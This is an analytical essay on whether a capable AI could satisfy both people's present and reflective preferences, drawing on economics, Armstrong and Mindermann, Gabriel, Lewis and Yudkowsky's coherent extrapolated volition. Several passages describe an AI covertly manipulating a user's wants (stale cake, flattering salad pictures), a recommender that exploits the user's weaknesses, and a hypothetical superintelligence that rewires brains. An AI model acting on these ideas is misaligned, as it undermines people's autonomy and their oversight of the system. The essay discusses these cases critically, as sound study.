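# Can a highly capable AI satisfy both what people want now and what they would want on reflection?

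## What the question asks: present wants, considered wants and a system that controls outcomes

Most methods in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want them to, start from what people choose, request or rate highly. But people often choose things they would not choose if they knew more and had time to think. Economists and philosophers studied this gap between present and considered wants long before any AI system could act on it. A system that only answers questions can let the person decide which wants to act on. A system that places the orders, manages the money and picks what appears on the screen has to act on some interpretation of what the person wants, and her present wants may call for a different action than her considered wants. A very capable system might face that choice all the time, or it might nearly always find an action that satisfies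 both.

Suppose Ruth has an AI system that runs her household, and one evening she asks it for dinner. She wants cake, as she has most evenings this month. She hasn't opened a letter from her doctor with a blood test result showing that she is close to diabetes. If she had read it and spent an hour thinking about the next ten years, she would want salad.

Ruth's *current preferences* are what she wants now, as her choices and requests show. Her *extrapolated preferences* are what she would want if she knew more, reasoned better and had time to reflect. These are hypothetical, since Ruth hasn't read the letter and thought about it for an hour, and philosophers disagree about how much such an idealized person may differ from the actual one. The extrapolated preferences are still Ruth's own, not her doctor's, so if she would still choose the cake when fully informed, she prefers it in both senses.

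A *controller* is an AI system that decides, or strongly shapes, which outcomes people get. Examples range from a feed that ranks videos to a hypothetical system that runs an economy. The controller's *option set* is everything it can bring about in a given situation. Ruth's system can get cake or salad tonight, while a more capable one that could invent a recipe and have someone cook it would have a larger option set. Greater capability may also help a controller work out what Ruth wants now or would want on reflection, though there is a theoretical limit to how much it can help.

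### Reading preferences from choices

The standard method for inferring wants from behaviour comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases. If a shopper buys bundle *a* when she could have afforded bundle *b*, she has shown a *revealed preference* for *a* over *b*. The theory requires her choices to be consistent, so she must not buy *b* on another day when *a* is also within her budget. If her purchases pass a somewhat stronger consistency test, an economist can construct a utility function, which gives each bundle a numerical score, and treat her as if she were maximizing it.

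According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice, without any reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. If the choice simply is the preference, Ruth cannot choose cake by mistake. Dietrich and List (2012) defend the opposite view in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They argue that preferences are real states and behaviour is evidence of them, much as electrons are real although nobody observes them directly. On this view, a choice can fail to match the person's preference.

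Many economists already distinguish two kinds of preferences. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that rationalize a person's observed actions, and *normative* preferences as those that represent her actual interests. The two often coincide, but the paper lists five conditions that make them more likely to differ: passive choice (she accepts the default), complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Ruth's dinner has benefits and drawbacks that come at different times, and a household system that reorders whatever she had yesterday would add passive choice.

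It is harder to tell, from behaviour alone, which choices are mistakes. If a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it, spectators conclude that she overlooked the threat, but a strong player who wanted to lose would make the same move. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and weakness of will. Her behaviour in every possible situation is her policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. They showed that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that satisfies this equation, because one possible planner outputs π no matter what reward function it receives.

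Ruth's month of cake is therefore consistent with her loving cake and planning well, wanting to be healthy but planning badly in the evening, or detesting cake and reliably doing the opposite of what would serve her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to choose among these, doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Some absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, including the one in which Ruth wants nothing and merely executes her policy. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so a sensible account of Ruth and its exact opposite are about equally simple. The account that people would recognize as true is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must record how strong each bias is and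 when it operates. They argue for this last claim but don't prove it.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so neither more observation nor a more powerful learning algorithm can help. The observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation cannot supply. People use these assumptions all the time and mostly agree on them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern *meta-preferences*, preferences about one's own preferences, such as the wish to be rid of unconscious prejudices.

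Machine learning has mostly relied on a crude assumption called Boltzmann rationality, which sets the probability of a choice *c* proportional to exp(β·E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of *c*. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option more reliably. This model treats errors as random noise, but Ruth's errors are systematic. If she makes the same mistake of eating cake thirty evenings in a row, fitting the model to her choices will wrongly show a strong preference for cake.

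In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose a better assumption, resource rationality, which treats many apparent errors as a sensible use of limited time and attention. An observer who adopts it gives more weight to decisions that people deliberated over for longer, and so moves from what people do towards what they would do if they were more thoughtful and informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. If it does, it does so by adding a normative assumption, so the theorem still holds. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

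An observer could also try to infer what a person wants from the reasoning inside their head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat, and she calls. She may have worked out the odds and want the money. Or she may take her opponent's confidence as a sign that he holds that hand, and want to lose to him because she is trying to seduce him. She makes the same move in both cases, even though the goals are opposite. An observer could tell them apart from the steps of her reasoning, but only by knowing what each step stood for, and working that out in a brain is a research problem of its own.

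### The two notions among the targets of alignment

Philosophers of AI have drawn finer distinctions than the one between present and considered wants. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with. The right-hand column applies each to Ruth.

| Target | What the system acts on | Ruth's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it, taken literally | "Cake", possibly a wedding cake for eighty |
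| Expressed intentions | What she means by it | A slice of the kind she usually has |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Cake, before she asks |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Salad |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Whatever serves her health and her life, whether or not she would ever ask for it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | A dinner that also takes account of others, animals included |

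Current preferences cover the first three rows, since both requests and choices count as evidence. Extrapolated preferences fit the fourth row, with time for reflection added. The normative preferences of Beshears and colleagues are closer to the fifth, because a person's interests can differ from her informed wants.

Gabriel has three objections to revealed preferences. First, people want things that harm them because they do not know better, are addicted, or discount the future steeply. Second, they have preferences about how other people live, some of them malicious. Third, their wants adapt to what they can get, so someone raised in deprivation may ask for little. Informed preferences remove many errors of fact and reasoning, but to find them somebody must apply a corrective filter to what people actually do, and the choice of filter is not an empirical matter. On Hume's view, which Gabriel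 cites, even a perfectly informed and consistent person may still want to harm herself or others. Gabriel ends up favouring the last row of the table, but the gap between the third row and the fourth is enough to cause problems in Ruth's case.

### Two kinds of conflict

Suppose that cake scores 9 out of 10 by Ruth's current preferences and 3 by her extrapolated ones, that salad scores 3 and 9, and that a score of 6 or more is good enough on either scale. A *jointly acceptable option* is one that scores at least 6 on both. Neither dish does, so Ruth's system faces a *conflict of acceptability*, a situation with no jointly acceptable option. If the system then finds a new food, say a baked dish of fruit, nuts and yoghurt, that scores 7 and 8, it has a jointly acceptable option.

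| Option | Current | Extrapolated | Jointly acceptable at 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 9 | 3 | No |
| Salad | 3 | 9 | No |
| New food | 7 | 8 | Yes |

The new food resolves the conflict of acceptability, but Ruth would still prefer the cake, and if she had read the letter she would still prefer the salad. This is a *conflict of the best*, in which the top option by current preferences is not the top option by extrapolated preferences, even though another option may be acceptable by both. The new food scores two points lower than the cake on her current preferences and one point lower than the salad on her extrapolated preferences.

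The claim that capable systems would rarely face conflicts is far more plausible for the first kind than for the second, and even there it depends on the threshold. The new food would fail if the threshold were raised to 8, and plain cake would pass if it were lowered to 3. The result also depends on the period over which scores are averaged, because cake and salad on alternate evenings would average 6 on both scales and barely pass. The controller doesn't have to trade one scale against the other, though, because the test compares each score only with its own threshold.

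Gorman and Armstrong built a small model in which the videos a user is most likely to finish differ from the ones she would enjoy most. A recommender picks one video a day from 1,000 for a simulated user. Each video has five features that affect how much she enjoys it and five that work as tricks, such as cliff-hangers. She finishes a video with probability exp(−Δ<sub>R</sub>² − Δ<sub>p</sub>²), where Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and her tastes and Δ<sub>p</sub> is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. The video's value to her depends only on her tastes and is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², compared with zero for doing something else. If the recommender knows everything about her and maximizes finished videos, she finishes about 77% of them, and their value to her is about −2.4 per video. If it picks what she would enjoy most, she finishes 46%, and the value is about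 +3.

In this model, what the user watches represents her present wants, and what she enjoys represents her considered wants. Learning more made one recommender worse. It started out knowing only her tastes, and it chose worse videos for her as it discovered her weaknesses. The size of the loss means little, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the constants. Neither recommender looked for a video that did tolerably well on both measures, so the model doesn't show whether the user faced a conflict of acceptability.

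### Three ways a conflict can disappear

The new food ended Ruth's first conflict by adding an option. Her scores for cake and salad stayed where they were.

Ruth might instead open the letter. Cake then drops to 4 on her current scale and salad rises to 7, which makes salad both acceptable and the best option on either scale. Her wants have changed, but they have moved towards what she would want if she knew more, which is how extrapolated preferences are defined.

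The system might also change her present wants without telling her. It could order slightly stale cake for a month and put flattering pictures of salad beside the menu until salad scores 7. It could also change her considered wants, until even on reflection she no longer minds about the diabetes. Of the three methods, only adding an option leaves Ruth's wants unchanged.

A controller with access only to Ruth's orders would have trouble telling the letter from the stale cake, because both end with her asking for salad. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar pair, informative and manipulative advertisements, and propose that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves their real reward function badly. Applying this test requires already having that reward function. The test also has no neutral baseline, so a system that merely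 fails to make Ruth perfectly rational counts as overriding her, while one that took control of her to make her rational would pass. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". The limits of legitimate influence on a person's wants are an ethical question, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard as unsettled.

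## The argument that a capable enough system would find an option that suits both

Ruth's system resolved one conflict by inventing a dish. A system that could invent ten thousand dishes would have many more chances to resolve such conflicts, and one that could rearrange much of the world would have even more. The optimistic argument is that a system with enough options would nearly always find one that suits both what people want now and what they would want on reflection.

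A pseudonymous forum writer, williawa, defends a sweeping version of this argument. Discussions of superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, often raise the worry that nobody's work will matter any more, or that building today's values into a machine will stop people from improving them. In williawa's view, designing a good future is a "trivial problem" provided that the system reliably does what a person wants, because it will look for another solution if she dislikes the first.

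For example, most people would be glad now if machines took over their tedious jobs, but later, with nothing left that needed them, they might wish that their efforts made a difference. In williawa's account, the system might start by changing their brains so that they found meaning in whatever they did. If they objected, it would find something else. As a last resort, it could set up a world with real challenges, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence and then destroy itself, so that success or failure depended on people. This last option would give people what they want on reflection but not what they want now, because some of the tedious jobs would presumably come back.

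If people reject every option, williawa says, the system has already searched more thoroughly than humans could, so worrying beforehand would not have helped. A commenter on *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems*, an essay that argues for halting AI development, makes a similar argument. If researchers solve alignment, the commenter writes, the remaining problem is like getting the right candidate elected president, which is very difficult but not a conceptual puzzle.

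The claims above concern a single ranking, whatever the person really prefers. The essay *Alignment* makes a related claim about considered wants alone. It argues that if a language model were given the goal of doing what a particular person would have wanted after careful thought, a smarter model would understand that goal better. Neither the essay nor the thread shows that one option can satisfy two rankings at once.

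### The argument in steps

For two rankings, the argument needs more steps than williawa gives it:

1. A more capable controller has more options.
2. Some share of those options is good enough by the person's current preferences, and some share is good enough by her extrapolated preferences.
3. An option that is good enough by one ranking can also be good enough by the other.
4. So as the option set grows, the chance that it contains a jointly acceptable option approaches certainty.
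5. A capable controller can recognize such an option and carry it out in time.
6. So a capable enough controller rarely faces a conflict of acceptability.

Step 4 is easy to check with invented numbers. Suppose one option in 100 is excellent by current preferences, one in 100 is excellent by extrapolated preferences, and the two rankings are independent, so an option's place in one doesn't help predict its place in the other. Then one option in 10,000 is excellent by both. If the controller has *N* options drawn at random, the chance that at least one is excellent by both is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*N*</sup>.

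| Options | Average number excellent by both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Almost certain |

The odds improve quickly, and a real controller could do better because it would not have to draw options at random. A cook who wants something sweet that is also good for blood sugar, for example, can start from fruit and nuts. But a large number of options can be misleading if they are too similar, since ten thousand recipes for sponge cake would help Ruth hardly more than one.

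The independence of the two scores matters even more. Their correlation, *r*, runs from −1, where a higher score on one scale always means a lower score on the other, to +1, where the scores rise and fall exactly together. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and *r* is 0.5, roughly one option in 800 is in the top 1% on both scales, so a controller with a million options would almost certainly find one. If *r* is −0.8, fewer than one in ten trillion is, and the controller would almost certainly find none.

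### Further from the best on either scale

Even when the search finds an option that suits both, the best option by one standard is usually not the best by the other, as with Ruth's new food. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains why the top scorers on one measure tend not to be the top scorers on another, even when the two measures are correlated. The average NBA basketball player is about six foot seven, but thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves are very good but not the best of their time.

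Lewis thinks the separation would appear even without hidden trade-offs, which he considers common, such as harm from too much height or too fast a serve. He imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that these are independent. For every ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are around 500 who are three above. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around the average.) None of the ten is likely to be exceptionally conscientious too, but some of the 500 probably are, and they end up richer than the ten.

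The same is true of Ruth's dinners if her two rankings are correlated but not identical. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the best option on her current scale scores 4, its expected score on her extrapolated scale is only 4*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two scales. Lewis gives the same example with *r* = 0.5, so that a score of +4 on one measure gives an expected +2 on the other, though he calls the 0.5 "R-square" when it should be the correlation.

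A controller does better if it picks the option whose lower score is highest. An option's lower score can't exceed the average of its two scores. Across options, that average has a standard deviation of √((1 + *r*)/2), which is less than 1 unless *r* is 1. With very many options, the best level reachable on both scales at once is therefore about √((1 + *r*)/2) times the best level reachable on one alone.

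| Correlation *r* | Best option by current preferences alone: current, extrapolated | Best level reachable on both | As a share of the best on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2 | 3.5 | 87% |
| 0 | 4, 0 | 2.8 | 71% |
| −0.8 | 4, −3.2 | 1.3 | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the controller gives up half a point on Ruth's current scale and gains one and a half points on her extrapolated scale. This trade is a good reason to look for options that suit both, even where a controller could follow one ranking alone. At a correlation of −0.8, the compromise is far worse than either favourite, though still better than average.

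The percentages are limits that smaller option sets do not reach. When the scales are independent, the exact levels are easy to work out. The next table shows the score that, on average, one option would exceed, first on a single scale and then on both.

| Options | One scale | Both scales | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.33 | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.72 | 2.33 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 3.09 | 1.7 |
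| 1,000,000,000,000 | 7.03 | 4.75 | 2.3 |

Suppose Ruth accepts anything that scores at least 2.33, which is the top 1%. With 100 options, the controller will probably find none that passes on both scales. With 10,000 it has a fair chance of finding one, and with a million it should easily find one. But the conflict over which option is best grows, because the gap between the best joint option and the best option on one scale increases from 1.0 to 1.7 over the same range.

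This is awkward for williawa, who wants the system to satisfy a person's preferences as fully as possible. A system that maximized either Ruth's current preferences or her extrapolated ones would not choose the joint option. The argument works for two rankings only if the controller accepts an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best one.

The gap also depends on how the scores are distributed. Normally distributed scores have no upper limit, so the best score tends to keep rising as options are added. Suppose instead that scores run from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely and the two scales independent. With 10,000 options, the best joint option typically scores about 9.9 on both scales, and with a million about 9.99, so the gap almost disappears. Much therefore depends on whether wants can be fully satisfied, and whether plentiful resources would be enough to do it.

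People may also overestimate how often their two kinds of wants conflict, because they notice only the options worth considering. Ruth doesn't want gravel for dinner, now or on reflection, and her two rankings of all possible dinners probably agree quite well. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* describes this statistical effect, known as Berkson's paradox. If you keep only the cases with a high combined score, two measures that are positively correlated overall can look negatively correlated. Schools tend to admit pupils with similar total scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, so within a school the pupils who are better at mathematics tend to be worse at the verbal part. Ruth's two wants may seem deeply opposed when she chooses between cake and salad for the same reason. This only partly solves the controller's problem, because it has to choose among the good options, where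 the two wants really do conflict.

### What has to hold for the argument to work

The argument rests on at least six assumptions, and greater capability helps with only some of them.

- The controller aims for thresholds, and the thresholds stay where they are. If Ruth compares every dinner with the best one the system could have made, her threshold rises with the option set. A threshold one standard deviation below the best would fail in every row of the last table.
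- The two rankings are not strictly opposed. Suppose Ruth is leaving the doctor's letter unopened because she doesn't want to know the result tonight, while on reflection she would want to know it tonight. No option lets her both know and not know. A controller could search a trillion options without finding one, because logic rules it out. It could tell her only that she should ring the doctor, but whether that is good enough by both rankings depends on how firmly she holds each want.
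- The controller knows both rankings well enough to recognize a jointly acceptable option.
- The person cares only about outcomes. If Ruth wants to choose her own dinner, a better dinner that the system chose will not satisfy that want.
- There is enough time. A controller that needed one second to assess each of 10,000 dishes would take nearly three hours, and Ruth wants to eat at seven. More capability would help here, unless the slow part is waiting to see how Ruth reacts.
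- The controller does not create the agreement by tampering with her wants, as the month of stale cake would.

The assumption about knowledge matters more than it may seem to. Lewis notes that estimates and true values also separate at the extremes, so the options that look best usually turn out somewhat worse than they looked. Suppose the controller's estimate of each of Ruth's scores has a correlation of 0.5 with the true score. A dish with an estimated score of 2.33 then has an expected true score of only about 1.2.

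A careful controller would allow for this by requiring estimates twice as high. But if the two scales are independent, the controller would need several hundred billion options to expect one that appears to score 4.65 on both, compared with 10,000 if it knew the scores exactly. Understanding Ruth somewhat better could help more than adding an enormous number of new recipes.

### Measures of value that agree only in familiar situations

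Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem limits what anyone can infer from behaviour alone. Armstrong also has a broader objection that bears on this assumption. He sorts the practical ways of finding out what a person values into four groups. An observer can study what she does, assuming she is more or less rational, or ask her what she values. He can also look at emotions such as regret, surprise and joy, or specify a procedure for working out her values, such as having idealized versions of people deliberate about them.

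These methods are very different, and Armstrong asks why anyone would expect them to agree. He answers that they agree in everyday situations, where a person who regrets something usually says so and tries not to repeat it. He compares this to a town with only two kinds of weather, bright sunshine and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together there, so any one of them is enough to identify the weather. If the town then has rain or a dull, windless day, the measurements no longer match, which shows that none of them measured "the weather" itself.

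A capable AI system could take people out of familiar situations, and Armstrong thinks people should want it to. A world without absolute poverty, for example, would be unfamiliar. But in such a world, a person's choices might favour one outcome, her stated values a second and her regrets a third. When these ways of inferring her values disagree, he argues, they provide no basis for deciding which is closest to her values. Choosing between them requires a theory of what human values are.

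The methods also fail in ordinary life. In 1919 some Chicago White Sox players were trying to lose, like the chess player who gives away her queen on purpose. People do not state their values frankly in a courtroom, and filmgoers pay to be frightened. Most people recognize these exceptions easily, but nobody has written down a rule for identifying them, and people do not always agree about them. A designer who uses her own judgement to correct each method soon has to correct her corrections, and human judgements about what counts as rational are inconsistent.

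This objection challenges a central part of the option-set argument, because a larger option set helps mainly by including things that nobody has tried. Ruth's behaviour, words and regrets give some indication of how she would react to a baked dish of fruit and nuts, but much less of how she would react to a treatment that made cake harmless to her and also dulled her interest in food. The controller's estimates are therefore likely to be worst for the options that extra capability adds.

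Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, applies the same idea to happiness, which he treats as a mixture of correlated things, including positive emotions, satisfaction with life and a sense of meaning. People who weight these differently will agree about most ordinary lives but disagree about extreme ones. Few people in the past needed to decide whether a universe converted into nervous tissue feeling euphoria would be happy. A sufficiently powerful controller would have to know whether Ruth would count such a universe as a success.

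Sometimes a person may have no ranking for the controller to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who prefers *A* to four other things has no need to rank the four. Such gaps can sometimes be filled in only one way, typically when they come from a lack of knowledge or reflection. Ruth's extrapolated preferences would then settle what her current ones leave open, and the controller would have more room to satisfy both. A commenter on *Preferences are confusing* goes further, saying that people often have no meaningful preference about things they have never encountered. If so, Ruth has to form a view of a wholly new option before the controller can look it up.

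Conitzer describes a more severe version of the problem with a story about ants served by humans. The humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, so they build bridges and defend the nest. They never do science, because ants have no concept of it. Human concepts might likewise be too limited to guide a superintelligence. A controller that searched for options that are good by Ruth's current concepts could miss what she would value most, however many options it had.

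### Whether wiser people could settle it

The computer engineer Wei Dai challenged the part of Armstrong's argument that deals with idealized deliberation. In one such proposal, a group of simulated humans in an ideal environment would work out, as well as they can, what humans value. Wei Dai asked why their answer wouldn't be at least roughly right, and how people today could expect to do any better if it wasn't.

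Armstrong replied that such a procedure could fail in recognizable ways. Social pressure within the group might go wrong, or its members might become twisted in ways that nobody can yet predict. He argued that because people outside the procedure can describe these failures, its output can't define human values. The procedure might still be a good way to estimate them.

Another participant objected that the simulated people could also look at themselves from outside. They could isolate parts of the process, inspect them and fix any problems they could foresee. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because any problem can be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself and did not trust a group without him to notice them before it had changed its members too much. Adding more people would bring in more ideas, but also more of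 the social pressures that worried him.

They agreed on more than this suggests. When someone proposed that a good core of considerations might be enough for a deliberating group to work out the rest, Armstrong accepted this and added that a theory of values would be a direct way to supply some of that core. His objection therefore shows that a controller can't assume extrapolated preferences will match whatever measure happened to work in familiar cases, not that those preferences are unknowable.

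Another suggestion in the same discussion was to combine several imperfect methods, because each fails in its own way. This resembles the test for a jointly acceptable option but uses more scales, and each added scale makes such an option harder to find. If an option had to be in the top 1% by all four of Armstrong's groups of methods, and they were independent, only one option in 100 million would pass. The commenter who proposed a similar scheme, in which different groups would have to approve an action by a large majority, worried that it might permit no action at all. Armstrong asked how anyone would know that a method had failed without a theory of what it was supposed to measure.

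### Considered wants that a person has to live out

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on alignment, replied to williawa with a more fundamental objection to the assumption that a controller can know both rankings. He argues that what a person can say today about how the world should be is not yet her preference, because she also endorses a process of working out a more considered judgement. Until that process is complete, she has no definite preference for a system to identify. The process might be more like living a life, or several, with time to learn things and have further ideas, than like doing a calculation.

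A controller could try to predict the result of a person's reflection. Nesov sees two obstacles. First, the person should have authority over how she reflects, so the controller would have to predict the outcome of the process she would choose, not of a convenient substitute. Second, the only way to predict where a very long life leads might be to simulate it in detail. The simulated person could matter morally as much as a living one, so making the prediction would amount to making somebody live that life. If Ruth wanted to reflect in the company of other people, the controller would have to simulate a whole society.

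williawa doesn't see this as an objection. If Ruth wants her preferences to develop by living, she wants that now, so a system that does what she wants will let it happen. It will also respect any limits she places on the process, such as a ban on creating simulated people. Even if the system can't work out what she would eventually prefer, it will at least know that she doesn't want the world put into a random and irrecoverable state.

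This is a good answer, but it changes the claim. One of the two rankings doesn't exist yet, so the system can't find an outcome that scores well on both. Instead, it finds a course of action that Ruth accepts now and that leaves her able to choose later. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes something similar for humanity as a whole. He calls it "viatopia", a good intermediate state to aim for instead of a finished utopia.

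Keeping options open works best when waiting does little harm. Ruth can spend years deciding what kind of life she wants, but she has to eat tonight, and a decade of dinners will have affected her health before she decides. Another participant in williawa's thread raised a related problem with large changes. Letting people live in a radically different world for a few years is one of the best ways to learn whether they like it, but nobody would yet trust a superintelligence to build one as a trial.

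More capability might not shorten the process either. A commenter on *Pausing AI is the best answer to post-alignment problems* reports that Nesov places a strict condition on outside help. If a system showed someone a list of value systems to choose from, her choice would be illegitimate unless she could have come across the same list in a history without superintelligence or strong persuasion. The option-set argument depends on a system discovering options that no human would have thought of, but under this condition the system would have to keep those options out of her reflection.

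The essay adds that a system that lets people keep changing their minds has to accept correction from them, and the first person to gain control of it could use it to take over the world while everyone else was still reflecting. One commenter replies that the system could refuse to help anyone seize power and accept changes to its values only through a legitimate process that several parties approve. The author, who had doubted that anyone is close to such a design, answers that any value fixed in advance would have to be exactly right, because nobody could change it later.

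## Coherent extrapolated volition: acting on what people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal for building a system around extrapolated preferences comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggests that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured further in one another's company. The system would act only on wishes that these improved people largely shared. Yudkowsky calls what a person would want in these conditions her *volition*, which is close to her extrapolated preferences but also gives weight to her wish to be a better person.

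The essay is openly unfinished, and its author warned that he might scrap the idea within a year, but he didn't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on an alignment reference site, still presents the idea as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but only for builders who can reliably give a system very complicated goals. The page advises against trying it on the first advanced AI.

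### The diamond in the other box

Fred knows that one of two boxes contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A would not help Fred. Fred would be disappointed and would later wish he had taken box B. He would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. He wanted the diamond all along, and preferred box A only because he guessed the diamond was in it.

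If a helper opens both boxes, Fred sees the diamond and asks for B, so his current and extrapolated preferences no longer conflict. The helper could also quietly move the diamond into box A, another option on Yudkowsky's list of things to try. Fred would then get both the box he asked for and the diamond without changing his mind, much as Ruth's new food gave her an acceptable dinner without changing her tastes. Neither solution takes much capability, because the helper only has to know where the diamond is and act before Fred takes the box away.

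Faster thinking can remove a conflict just as easily. Suppose someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but if she thought for another week, she would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. She wants the banana either way, so a controller can show her the better method or hand her the banana.

Fred's plan to kill Steve is a harder case. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. A system that could read Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the murder would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

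But explaining all this to Fred may not stop him from wanting Steve dead tonight. A controller could prevent Steve from hurting anyone, which would address the reason Fred gives but not his hatred. No controller, however capable, can make Steve both alive and dead, so the conflict will last as long as Fred hates him.

Whole societies can be in Fred's position. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he expects that most of them would still have recoiled from interracial marriage. No single fact would have changed their minds. A controller limited to options those abolitionists accepted both then and on reflection might have ended slavery but kept the laws against interracial marriage. Yudkowsky thinks even a very good future is certain to contain something that would horrify people today. If he is right,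 people would, on reflection, want some things that they now find unacceptable.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three terms for what can go wrong when a system extrapolates someone's wishes. He called the terms ad hoc and expected to replace them.

*Spread* is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things no system can predict. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If Fred would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one, the controller can't satisfy him either way. He would also be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, but was still indignant at finding box A empty. Telling him the truth would not help then, although moving the diamond to box A still would.

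*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it, as Fred would about the diamond. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky places Fred's change of heart about Steve at this distance. At a long distance, she would find the result too incomprehensible even to be outraged by it.

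The further an extrapolated wish is from what a person wants now, the harder it is for her to check that the wish is hers. She can read a letter from her doctor and notice that she now prefers salad, but she can't check a system's claim about what she would want after ten thousand years of thought. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky also thinks that giving someone a genie that would warn him about a fatal wish and then grant it would be little better than shooting him, so he does not apply the same rule to superintelligence.

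Yudkowsky gives people's distant extrapolated selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky would not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he would stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

This asymmetry makes a jointly acceptable option much easier to find. Suppose one option in 100 is excellent by Ruth's current preferences, and her distant self can rule out only the worst tenth of all options. If the two rankings are independent, about one option in 110 passes, compared with one in 10,000 if both selves have to find it excellent. But Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule later in the same essay. He worried that strict requirements for agreement would make the programmers' first design too hard to correct,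 and decided such requirements might belong only in the society the system eventually helped create.

### Acting only on shared wishes

The word "coherent" in the proposal's name refers to a limit on what the system does. Yudkowsky says he doesn't assume people's extrapolated wishes will be coherent, in a remark reproduced on the Alignment Forum's page on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The system should act only on the parts that are coherent. Where reflection could lead in several directions, the system should keep acceptable paths open and not choose between them.

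Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. In the 2004 essay, a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would still object, on reflection, to a machine that turned them into paperclips, but they would probably never agree on the best pizza toppings. The system should therefore stop the machine and leave the choice of toppings alone. If people's wishes are too chaotic for a system early in its development to extrapolate at all, Yudkowsky wants it to ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

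He also guesses that people would want the system to look for a good enough solution instead of the best one. The system would give civilization "emergency first aid" and leave people to decide their own future. This approach is close to finding a jointly acceptable option, applied to many possible considered selves at once. It also leaves more room for current preferences, because people keep choosing for themselves wherever the system does nothing.

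But doing nothing also has consequences. Ruth's dinners affect her health while her possible selves still disagree. If options won't stay open on their own, the system can keep them open only by acting.

What improved people agree on could also conflict with what some of them would want on reflection. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial design because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the system.

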